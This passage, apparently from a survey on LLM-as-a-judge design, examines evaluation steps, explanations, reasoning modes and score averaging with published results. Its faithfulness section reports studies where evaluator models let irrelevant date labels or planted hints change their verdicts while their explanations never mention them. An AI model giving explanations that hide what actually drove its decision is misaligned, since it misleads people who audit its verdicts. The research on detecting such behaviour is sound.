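An average over many items can hide these changes because some scores go up while others go down. The changes matter more when individual verdicts have consequences, such as blocking a response or failing a student. One remedy is to fix the interpretation of the rubric in advance. RULERS, the evaluator in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), converts the rubric into a locked scoring specification and afterwards adjusts the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o-mini, its agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable when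 the researchers paraphrased the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. Agreement tended to shift more for methods that used the raw rubric text.

Another approach uses this instability to flag verdicts that may be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five models choose the better of two answers under a standard rubric, a strict one and one that asks for evidence first, with the answers in both orders. They combined the size of the shifts across these conditions with two measures of the models' uncertainty to give each item a risk score. On LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, the majority verdict was wrong for 37.1% of all items but only 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The method needs no human labels, but it takes six calls per model for each item, so it makes most sense where a person can review the half with the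 highest scores.

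## Written evaluation steps

A criterion defines what the model should judge, and evaluation steps describe how to judge it. For example, the steps might be to pick out an article's main points and then check the summary against them. A person can write the steps, but G-EVAL, which popularized the idea, has the model write them itself.

### How G-EVAL works

Liu and colleagues designed G-EVAL on the view that some criteria need more detailed instructions than a definition, and that writing these by hand for every task takes too long. The method works as follows:

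1. The researcher writes a task introduction and a criterion. For coherence, the introduction announces a summary of a news article, to be rated on one quality. The criterion defines coherence as good structure and organisation, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The researcher adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model continues the text with a numbered list.
3. The researcher pastes the list into the prompt below the criterion, where it stays the same for every item.
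4. For each item, a program adds the article, the summary and a form with a single blank for the score.
5. The model fills in the blank with a number and nothing else. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

For coherence, the model wrote three steps: read the article and find its topic and key points; read the summary and check whether it covers them in a clear and logical order; and give a score from 1 to 5.

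Liu and colleagues call these steps a "chain of thought", which is confusing. The term usually means that a model reasons in writing about the problem in front of it before it answers. In G-EVAL, the model writes the steps before it has seen any item, and it writes no reasoning when it scores one. With c for the task and criterion, x for the item and M for the model, as before, the two stages are

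steps = M(c)

score = g(M(p(c, steps, x)))

The first line doesn't include the item x, so the steps are the same for every item. The output doesn't show whether the model followed them, because the model never writes down the key points it was told to find. For engagingness, a dialogue criterion, the last step is to explain the rating briefly, but the model can't do this because the form accepts only a score.

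The first line also limits what the steps can contribute. Everything in them comes either from the criterion or from what the model learned in training. They can prompt the model to make a check it would otherwise skip, but they can't add new information about the human raters' standards.

### The evidence for G-EVAL's steps

To measure how much the steps help, Liu and colleagues removed them from the GPT-4 prompt and scored SummEval again. They also tried a simple prompt that only asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each quality. Their table labels this version G-EVAL without the "description", but it lacks the task introduction, the criterion and the steps. The figures below are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

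| Criterion | Full prompt | Without steps | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.513 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.421 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | 0.483 | 0.447 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.479 |
| Average as published | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.479 |
| Average of the four rows above | 0.536 | 0.520 | 0.465 |

The published averages don't match the results for the four criteria they are supposed to summarise. The steps add 0.014 in the published averages and the task introduction and criterion add 0.021, so the two seem to matter about equally. When the averages are recalculated, the steps add 0.016 and the task introduction and criterion add 0.055. Most of the benefit of G-EVAL's long prompt therefore seems to come from the introduction and criterion, which people wrote.

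The steps raised the correlation on all four criteria, but the largest gain, for fluency, is the most doubtful. Chiang and Lee found that the fluency scores in the GPT-4 responses released by Liu and colleagues came from a prompt without steps. They also couldn't reproduce the published correlations from those responses using the official code. G-EVAL's good results on QAGS, the test for unsupported claims, aren't evidence for steps either, because the prompt printed for that task doesn't contain any.

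### A second test with ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee noticed that the gains were often smaller than 0.02 and asked whether they were statistically significant and would hold for another model and dataset. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) score SummEval and Topical-Chat with and without steps, allowed it to output only a number, and averaged 20 scores per item. They reused G-EVAL's prompts where they could, but wrote a new one for fluency because the released prompt used a scale of 1 to 3 while the human raters had used 1 to 5.

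| Criterion | Pearson, no steps | Pearson, steps | Kendall, no steps | Kendall, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.359 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 | 0.185 | 0.286 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.358 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.468 | 0.404 | 0.391 |
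| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.566 |

On SummEval, written evaluation steps raised the Pearson correlation for three criteria and lowered it for fluency, and all four changes were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps lowered the correlation for groundedness and made no significant difference to the correlations for naturalness, coherence or engagingness.

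Both losses depend on how correlation is measured. Chiang and Lee computed Pearson correlations over the whole dataset and Kendall correlations separately for each article or conversation. For fluency, the steps lowered the Pearson correlation but raised the Kendall correlation, so they made ChatGPT slightly better at ordering the summaries of one article. The loss for groundedness also disappears when the Pearson correlation is averaged over conversations, where it is 0.685 with steps and 0.666 without. The evidence that steps do harm is therefore weak. The gain for coherence on SummEval, however, is large on both measures and several times larger than the gain Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4. A weaker model may gain more from being told to compare the summary with the article.

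Chiang and Lee also tested the steps on Topical-Chat alone, using a prompt that asks for a score followed by an explanation. The steps raised the Pearson correlation for naturalness (0.524 to 0.554), coherence (0.477 to 0.512) and engagingness (0.567 to 0.613) and lowered it for groundedness (0.580 to 0.555). They take this as another sign that steps are not particularly useful, which seems a little too negative given that three of the four correlations rose.

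### What the generated steps contain

According to Chiang and Lee, the results are mixed because generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion and the instructions. Their appendix includes all the steps, so readers can check this by crossing out whatever is already in the rest of the prompt.

The evaluation steps for fluency are to read the summary, evaluate its fluency by the criterion, and provide the rating, which adds nothing to the criterion itself. The steps for naturalness add nothing either. The steps for groundedness are to read the conversation, identify the given fact, read the reply, and determine whether it uses the fact, which only repeats the definition of groundedness.

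The steps for the other three SummEval criteria add more. For consistency, the model should first identify the main facts in the article and then look for errors in the summary. For relevance, it should identify the article's main points and assess how many the summary covers and how much of the summary is redundant. The coherence steps also call for a comparison with the article. These are the three criteria on which steps raised ChatGPT's Pearson correlation. This fits the explanation well, but three cases are few and their steps are similar.

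The coherence steps tell the model to check whether the summary covers the article's key points, but the criterion is about structure and doesn't mention coverage. A well-organised summary that omits half of those points should get a high score by the definition and a lower one by the steps. This apparently did no harm on SummEval, perhaps because the summaries that people found coherent also tended to cover more. It would matter to a designer who wants separate scores for coherence and relevance, because the steps for both include a check on coverage. Generated steps can change a criterion without anyone intending it, so someone should read them before they are used in thousands of prompts.

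### Longer procedures

If generated steps leave things out, an obvious remedy is to ask for more of them. Fujisaki and colleagues tried this on their dataset of research questions that GPT-4 had extracted from papers. They were in a good position to judge the result because their human annotators had followed a written procedure, which for the problem score was:

1. Read the abstract and introduction.
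2. Extract the problem that the paper addresses.
3. Confirm that this is the specific problem of the paper, and not the general problem of its field.
4. Score how well the extracted research question captures the problem, from 0 to 2.

The model's own procedure had five steps: identify the central problem, understand its scope, compare it with the research question, check for missing elements, and give a score from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. This procedure resembles the human one but has no equivalent of the third step.

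That step matters for a paper about chatbots that give the same bland reply to everything. A research question about "improving chatbots" describes the problem of the whole field rather than the paper's own. An annotator who follows the procedure would notice this, but a model without the step might accept the question as a fair description.

Fujisaki and colleagues asked for 10 and then 30 evaluation steps, hoping the steps would include the missing check. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores for the problem, the method, and whether the question has the required format.

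| Number of steps | Problem | Method | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 0.121 | 0.493 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.494 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 0.153 | 0.485 | −0.058 |

The longer lists didn't fully reproduce what the annotators did. The correlation rose a little for the problem score, stayed the same for the method score, and fell to slightly below zero for format. With 217 research questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Fujisaki and colleagues conclude that the model lacks specialised knowledge of how researchers read papers, and that extra steps can't make up for it.

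A person could instead add the missing step by hand, a simpler option that they mention but didn't test. The instruction to distinguish a paper's problem from its field's problem takes one sentence, and a model may well be able to follow it even if it wouldn't have generated it.

### Procedures written by people

Steps written by a person can include information the model lacks. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for scoring meeting minutes. Results from the 2023 round of the challenge showed why one was needed. GPT-4's scores for four different qualities were nearly interchangeable, with correlations above 0.8. GPT-4 also ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people less than two thirds of the time, and often barely more than the half expected from guessing.

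The new prompt first tells GPT-4 to list the key pieces of information in the minutes and link each to evidence in the transcript. GPT-4 then writes a short justification and a score for each quality. Finally, it returns to its lowest score and checks whether the definitions would allow a higher one. Unlike G-EVAL's steps, these must produce written output, so a reader can see whether the model carried them out. The organisers hoped this would make the scores more reliable, but they couldn't check because they had no money for human ratings of the 2025 minutes.

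The design gives some reason for doubt. Linking statements to evidence should help with adequacy and relevance, but it has little to do with grammar or fluency. The last step can only raise the lowest of the four scores, so it pushes them closer together, which is the problem the organisers had wanted to fix.

There is better evidence for guidance from experts on a particular task. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write expert reports, compares prompts of increasing detail against 90 ratings of 45 reports by specialists in each report's topic. Adding expert guidance for the specific task gave the highest correlation with the specialists' ratings. It also increased agreement among five evaluator models, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for a plain prompt and 0.32 for a prompt that added only broad dimensions of quality. The guidance covers things that a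 non-expert would overlook in a report on that topic. It is closer to a list of things to look for than to a numbered procedure, but it supplies the kind of knowledge that Fujisaki and colleagues found missing.

Adding detail can still lower an evaluator's agreement with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three representative examples to rubrics for student essays, and scored each criterion in a separate call. For essays on one topic, the Kendall correlation between GPT-4o and human scores for organisation rose from 0.497 with separate calls alone to 0.544 with all the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.547 to 0.529. Across their experiments, examples and context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. Because the same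 changes can affect models differently, a designer who switches models should test the procedure again.

### A new plan for each task

G-EVAL's fixed list suits a benchmark where every item is a news summary, but it makes less sense when one item is a poem and the next is a proof. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced EvalPlanner, which picks the better of two responses. It writes a new plan for every instruction and then carries it out in writing. The model sees only the instruction when it writes the plan, so it can't tailor the plan to a response it prefers.

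In one example, the instruction is to extract two attributes of a restaurant, its name and type, from a short description. The plan is to check that a response includes both attributes, that their values match the description, and that the response adds nothing else. While following the plan, the model finds that response A also lists the location and price, and it picks response B. The check for extra attributes is useful here, and a general definition of quality would not have included it.

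The same plan also mistakenly gives "French pub" as the correct type, although the instruction asks only for the type and "pub" is a correct answer. The model then marks down both responses for leaving out "French". This didn't affect the verdict because both responses were faulted for the same thing, but an evaluator that scores one response at a time would have taken a point off a correct answer.

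Saha and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama 3.1 70B evaluator and tested them on RewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 84.0% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2% |
| Plan limited to a list of criteria | 83.9% |
| Plan limited to verification questions | 84.8% |
| Free-form plan | 86.8% |
| Free-form plan, with further training on good and bad examples | 90.5% |

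Free-form plans beat lists of criteria by 2.9 points, so it helps to let the model choose the form of the plan. But they beat the version with no plan by only 0.6 points. Most of the improvement came from the training used for the version in the last row. The researchers sampled several plans and several ways of carrying out each one, then trained the model to prefer the reasoning that had led to the correct verdict. The known verdicts provided evidence about whether a plan works, which is missing when a plan is written from the instruction alone. AutoCalibrate uses human scores in a similar way to choose between drafts of a criterion.

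These results don't isolate the effect of planning, because EvalPlanner also analyses the responses in writing before it decides. The checklist experiment by Furuhashi and colleagues has a related limitation, because it compares two kinds of written analysis. The model either answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each checklist question before judging, or wrote out its reasons first without a checklist. The lack of a consistent gain from checklists therefore doesn't show that using a checklist is no better than asking for a score alone.

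### When steps add information

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a model can improve its own instructions. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified existing rubrics without any human data. Different evaluators then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. The clarified rubric fixed one interpretation of the vague parts, and nothing ensured that the human raters had used the same one.

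*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's in-house language model, reports that generated criteria helped its evaluator, DeepSeek-V3, agree with human annotators on which of two responses was better. Agreement (measured by kappa, which corrects for chance) rose from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries when the prompt included a generated checklist as guidance. On content generation, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the evaluator had to mark each criterion as passed or failed before giving an overall verdict.

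The starting points may explain the difference. The company's original prompt had no generated criteria, so a checklist could add a lot, whereas the other experiment started from rubrics that people had already written. G-EVAL's steps were also added to a human-written criterion, and with GPT-4 they added little.

When the criterion is good, the steps worth writing are those a reader couldn't guess from it, such as a check that the human raters made, a common error in this kind of text, or a rule for a difficult case. A step like "Read the summary carefully" can be left out. If nobody knows what the raters did, a few human-scored items are more useful than another 20 generated steps, because the designer can use them to test which procedure works.

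A step can also have the evaluator look for new information. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes evaluators that retrieve documents, inspect files or delegate part of the check to another model, then use the results in the verdict. Some follow a prescribed procedure, some plan for each input, and some revise the plan as results come in. If a summary contains a doubtful date, such an evaluator could look it up, while G-EVAL's model can only check it against the article.

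## Asking for an explanation of the score

Besides giving the model evaluation steps, a designer can ask it to explain its score. This adds one line to the prompt but makes the output much longer. How the explanation affects the score depends on which comes first.

### Four forms of output

Chiang and Lee compared four ways to end a prompt. The "score only" version is G-EVAL's form, which allows only a number. The free-answer version ends with a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5, and the model can reply in any form. The third asks for a score and then an explanation of it, and the fourth asks for a short analysis based on the criterion and then a score.

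Suppose a summary is in a sensible order but its last sentence repeats its first. These invented outputs show how the four forms could differ:

| Output form | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Score only | 4 |
| Free answer | 4 |
| Score, then explanation | Rating: 4. Rationale: The order is sensible, but the last sentence repeats the first. |
| Analysis, then score | Analysis: The order is sensible, but the last sentence repeats the first. Rating: 3. |

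Since the model writes from left to right, an explanation can influence only what comes after it. With q for the prompt, s for the score and e for the explanation, the probabilities of the last two outputs are

score, then explanation: P(s | q) × P(e | q, s)

analysis, then score: P(e | q) × P(s | q, e)

In the first line, the probability of the score doesn't depend on e, so a program could stop the model right after the number and get the same scores. In the second line it does depend on e, so a flaw that the model mentions in its analysis can lower the score. The score will probably also drop if the analysis wrongly states that the summary contains a false date.

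The *request* for an explanation is part of q and always comes before the score, so it can change the score even when the explanation itself can't.

### Chiang and Lee's experiment

Chiang and Lee tested all four endings on ChatGPT without evaluation steps, again averaging 20 scores per item. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval.

| Output form | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
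|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking for an explanation, whether before or after the score, gave higher correlations than asking for the score alone on every criterion. For coherence, asking for the analysis before the score nearly doubled the correlation and raised it above the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from G-EVAL's GPT-4 responses, although GPT-4 is a much stronger model. The Kendall correlations also rose on all four criteria. Neither order was clearly better, and Chiang and Lee suggest averaging scores from both.

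The results on Topical-Chat are weaker. Over the whole dataset, putting an explanation after the score raised the Pearson correlation from 0.408 to 0.524 for naturalness and from 0.358 to 0.580 for groundedness, but only from 0.443 to 0.477 for coherence and from 0.557 to 0.567 for engagingness. When averaged over conversations, the correlation fell from 0.507 to 0.472 for coherence and from 0.631 to 0.610 for engagingness.

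The paper prints the same four Pearson correlations for analysing first on Topical-Chat whether they are calculated over the whole dataset or averaged over conversations. At least one set must be a mistake, so it is hard to tell how much analysing first helped. For groundedness, the printed correlation is 0.725. The score-only correlation is 0.358 over the whole dataset and 0.666 averaged over conversations, so analysing first may have doubled the correlation or raised it only a little. The claim that explanations consistently improve agreement is therefore well supported for the summaries but not for the dialogues.

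Chiang and Lee also checked whether the SummEval results depended on the temperature or the wording. Their baseline was G-EVAL's combination of evaluation steps and a bare score. The table shows how the Pearson correlations changed when they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steps, score only | 0.450 to 0.356 | 0.403 to 0.263 |
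| Score, then explanation | 0.557 to 0.548 | 0.509 to 0.487 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 to 0.589 | 0.444 to 0.319 |

Explaining after the score was the most stable. Analysing first lost a good deal on relevance but stayed ahead of the baseline.

For the wording check, they began the prompt with a paragraph telling ChatGPT to be a helpful, polite and honest assistant. The baseline's correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.325, while both forms with an explanation reached 0.596. A paragraph telling ChatGPT to act as a professional human evaluator gave similar results. However, one row of those results is identical to a row from the temperature check and may be a copying error.

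Asking ChatGPT to analyse the summary before scoring it significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when the fluency prompt was the one released with G-EVAL, which didn't match the human raters' scale or criterion. Chiang and Lee think that ChatGPT follows the written criterion more closely when it has to analyse an item by it, which may explain why analysis helps in other cases. If so, asking for an analysis makes it more important to get the criterion right.

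### Why the score improved before the explanation

Surprisingly, asking for an explanation *after* the score also helped. Chiang and Lee hypothesize that ChatGPT tends to give a score that is easy to justify when told to justify it, and that scores close to the human ones are easier to justify.

The free-answer results suggest a simpler cause, which is that something about the score-only form may have made the scores worse. ChatGPT mostly answered the free question with a single number, as it did on the score-only form, yet the correlation rose on three of the four criteria. For consistency and fluency, the free answer did at least as well as a score followed by an explanation, so asking for an explanation apparently added nothing there. But asking for one raised the correlation by 0.097 for coherence and 0.185 for relevance compared with the free answer, and the simpler cause can't account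 for those gains.

The free questions also differ from the form in content. The coherence question is how well the sentences fit together, which restates the criterion right before the score.

In another experiment, a request for later reasons changed the scores of some models but not others. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 to 10, where 10 means severe problems. These are the average scores from two versions of GPT-4, with the output in the same format apart from the reasons:

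| Output form | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.34 | 7.54 |

The June version scored almost the same whether or not it had to give reasons after the score. The November version gave higher scores when it had to give reasons, whether before or after the score. Chen and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether any of these changes were improvements. Their prompt also contained special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When they removed the rules and rescored one set of dialogues, the differences between the output forms shrank. This fits the accident with the fluency prompt, where the output form also mattered more when the prompt contained particular rules.

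One could test the hypothesis by keeping the score first and varying only what the prompt requests afterwards, such as an explanation, a list of the people named in the article, or nothing. If the list of names helps as much as the explanation, ease of justification isn't the cause. A more direct test would force each score from 1 to 5 in turn, let the model justify it, and record the probability the model assigns to each justification. If Chiang and Lee are right, the justification for the score closest to the human one should usually be the most probable.

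### Tests on other models

*SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) also uses an explanation, but of the task rather than the score. The model gets the G-EVAL prompt for a criterion and explains what the task means, what is new in it and how it relates to prior knowledge. This explanation then goes into the prompt for every item, as G-EVAL's steps do.

SEEval was compared with G-EVAL and with Chiang and Lee's method, which asks for an analysis before the score. All three were run on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the figures are averages over the criteria.

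| Benchmark and measure | Scores per item | G-EVAL | Analysis, then score | SEEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat, Pearson | 1 | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.653 |
| Topical-Chat, Pearson | 20 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| SummEval, Spearman | 1 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.524 |
| SummEval, Spearman | 20 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.528 |

SEEval does best with a single score per item, and it then does about as well as analysing first does with 20 scores. Wu and colleagues call it 20 times more efficient because it needs one run where the other methods need 20 to do their best, but a single run on Topical-Chat took roughly the same time with all three methods.

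The results for the other models in the study count against the advice to always ask for an explanation. With one score per item, analysing first did worse than G-EVAL for Command R+ on both benchmarks (0.555 against 0.597 on Topical-Chat and 0.462 against 0.505 on SummEval) and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Topical-Chat (0.659 against 0.683), though it did better for Mistral Large 2 on both. Some of the benefit in 2023 may have come from averaging 20 different analyses, each of which could contain a point missing from the others.

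*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found no benefit on average from asking for an explanation. It tested 15 ways of prompting an evaluator on 25 open models. Each model had to choose the better of two responses, and the researchers averaged its accuracy over both orders of the responses.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Analyse each response separately, then compare | 67.9% |
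| Add a reference answer by GPT-4o | 67.7% |
| Have the model list criteria first | 67.1% |
| Verdict only | 66.2% |
| Nine explanations, each with a verdict, and a majority vote | 66.2% |
| One explanation, then the verdict | 65.6% |

Asking for one explanation made the verdicts slightly but significantly worse, and asking for nine only brought them back to the quality of verdicts given without any. Analysing the two responses separately helped, mainly on a set of deliberately difficult pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On long summarisation tasks, however, it lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 63.8%. The other two methods that did better than asking for a verdict alone give the model a standard to judge by. This agrees with Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that explanations add little once the criteria are detailed.

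An explanation has less to improve when an evaluator chooses between two responses than when it scores one, because the choice avoids the problem of ties. Scores from 1 to 5 given without explanations produce many ties, and averaging 20 scores with different explanations can break them.

The average also hides differences between models. In *REIFE*, weaker models tended to gain more from whichever method suited them best. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests explanations specifically, though it measures the consistency of verdicts rather than their agreement with people. In that 2025 study, removing the explanation generally made verdicts on easy pairs less consistent. On hard pairs, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

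### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in a part of the output that the user doesn't see. Such a model writes an analysis before the score even with a score-only prompt, and any explanation requested in the prompt is separate from that analysis. The designer's main choice is therefore whether to turn the reasoning on.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on RewardBench with three small Qwen3 models that can run in both modes. The table gives the accuracy of the largest, which has 4 billion parameters.

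| Evaluator | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Reasoning off, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. On safety, however, a rubric helped more than reasoning. Whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy someone else has set, and a model can't infer that policy by reasoning longer. Even with reasoning, the smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is no better than guessing.

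Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped mostly in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases the researchers read, reasoning helped when the evaluator had to check intermediate steps, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. The larger models had less to gain from reasoning because they already judged better without it.

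Their remedy is a small network that takes the prompt and both responses and decides, for each item, whether to switch reasoning on. It is trained to maximise accuracy while keeping average computation within a set limit. Training gives extra weight to the items where the network does badly or uses the most computation, so that it still works when the mix of items changes.

For summaries, the evidence mostly favours models without reasoning. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, used G-EVAL's prompts on SummEval and measured Kendall correlations with human ratings:

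| Model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, no reasoning | 0.462 | 0.331 | 0.356 | 0.446 | 0.399 |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | 0.381 | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.351 |

R1 did better than V3 only on consistency, the criterion that requires checking the summary's claims against the article. This resembles mathematics and coding, where reasoning helps because there is something definite to check. A smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs also did better on consistency than its ordinary counterpart, but two Llama models trained the same way did worse than theirs. R1 also had extra training that V3 lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

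The amount of reasoning often seems to make little difference. OpenAI's o3-mini had average correlations of 0.335, 0.333 and 0.337 on SummEval at low, medium and high effort. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) likewise reports almost equal accuracy at default and low effort. For English-to-German translation, however, o3-mini's Pearson correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high effort.

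Switching reasoning "on" also means different things for different models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which tests moral verdicts rather than text scores, found that the average reasoning of five leading models ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The models still agreed with one another about equally well with reasoning on or off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes how models often keep reasoning when told not to, so an instruction to give only the score doesn't reliably switch reasoning off. A designer who wants a bare score should check how many tokens the model produced.

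Chiang and Lee's advice is therefore still worth trying with a model that doesn't reason, particularly if the criterion is vague. Reasoning models analyse the item before they answer, so asking them for an explanation probably has little effect on the score. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compares prompts that differ only in that request while reasoning is on. Reasoning first can also make a model more certain of a single score, which matters if the designer plans to average several scores.

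### What the explanation is for

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't improve the score. It can record how the evaluator reached its decision, or it can give advice on improving the text, which Li and colleagues call feedback. The model needs to write different things for each use.

If the only aim is a more accurate score, the evaluator has to write its analysis before the score, and the program can then discard the analysis. Feedback for revision has to be specific and correct, but it doesn't have to be the reason for the score. If the evaluator points out that a summary gives the wrong year for a merger, the writer can correct the year whether or not the mistake lowered the score.

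An explanation used as an audit trail has to meet a higher standard. Someone checking a decision, such as a failed essay or a blocked response, needs the explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the score.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) grades an evaluator's reasons separately from its verdict. A reason passes if it names a specific, substantial fault in the rejected answer or a real strength of the chosen one. It fails if it only calls one answer "more complete" or praises the formatting. This catches empty explanations but doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because even a specific and correct reason may not have influenced the verdict.

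### Whether the stated reasons produced the score

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something irrelevant, checking whether the verdict changes, and, if it does, checking whether the explanation mentions the change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six models choose between two answers to a question or two pieces of creative writing. The researchers labelled one text as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels, using 100 pairs of each kind.

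Swapping the dates caused a 30-percentage-point change in how often GPT-4o picked the first answer. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the change was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of those explanations. A 30-point change means that the dates decided at least 30% of GPT-4o's pairs, so its explanations for those pairs left out something that determined the choice. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same method, also found that the explanations never mentioned the labels.

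Two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their explanations on the factual questions. Both still favoured the newer label, by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't remove their influence. On creative writing, the two models mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of explanations, although the dates still changed their choices by about 30 points.

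The prompt in these experiments asked for the verdict first, so the explanations couldn't have produced it. But an analysis written first isn't necessarily faithful either. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three prompts on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One asked for a verdict with a brief explanation, and another told the model to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third worked in stages:

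1. The model writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. The program locks the notes, so that the model can't change them.
3. The model scores each summary using only the notes.
4. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the justification has to refer to the notes.

In one test, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, with false labels saying what kind of system had written them. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the first two prompts, but only 5% to 22% with locked notes. Part of the improvement came from the models correctly calling most equivalent pairs a tie with locked notes, which they almost never did with the first prompt.

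In another test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. With the brief explanation, this moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary, compared with 9 to 14% with the list of criteria and at most 2% with locked notes. Telling the model to go through the criteria made it more susceptible to padding, perhaps because it could count the extra text as completeness. Locked notes seem to have helped because they required quotations before any verdict, though the study tested only small models, and only on summaries.

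Reasoning models still have this problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which isn't about evaluators, plants a hint in a model's reasoning that leads it to leave an expected item out of a list, then asks the model why the item is missing. The hint affects the answer, but the model's later explanation tends not to mention it. For an audit, the reasoning before the score is therefore better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, and swapping a suspicious label or padding a text to see whether the score changes is better evidence than either.

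## Sampling several scores and combining them

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. The output shows only the score, so a 3 that was almost certain looks the same as a 3 that was about as likely as a 4. A designer can recover some of this information by reading the probabilities or by asking for the score many times.

### Two ways to get a finer score

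The first method weights each possible score s by its probability p(s) and adds up the results:

score = Σ p(s) · s

Suppose a model has these probabilities for two summaries:

| Score | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Most likely score | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted score | 3.4 | 2.6 |

An evaluator that takes the most likely score gives both summaries a 3. Weighting each possible score by its probability gives the first summary 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and the second 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, so the first summary rates higher.

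The second method draws N scores at a temperature above 0 and averages them. This is the same formula with each probability replaced by the share of samples that had that score. If the model gives summary A a 3 twelve times and a 4 eight times, the average is again 3.4.

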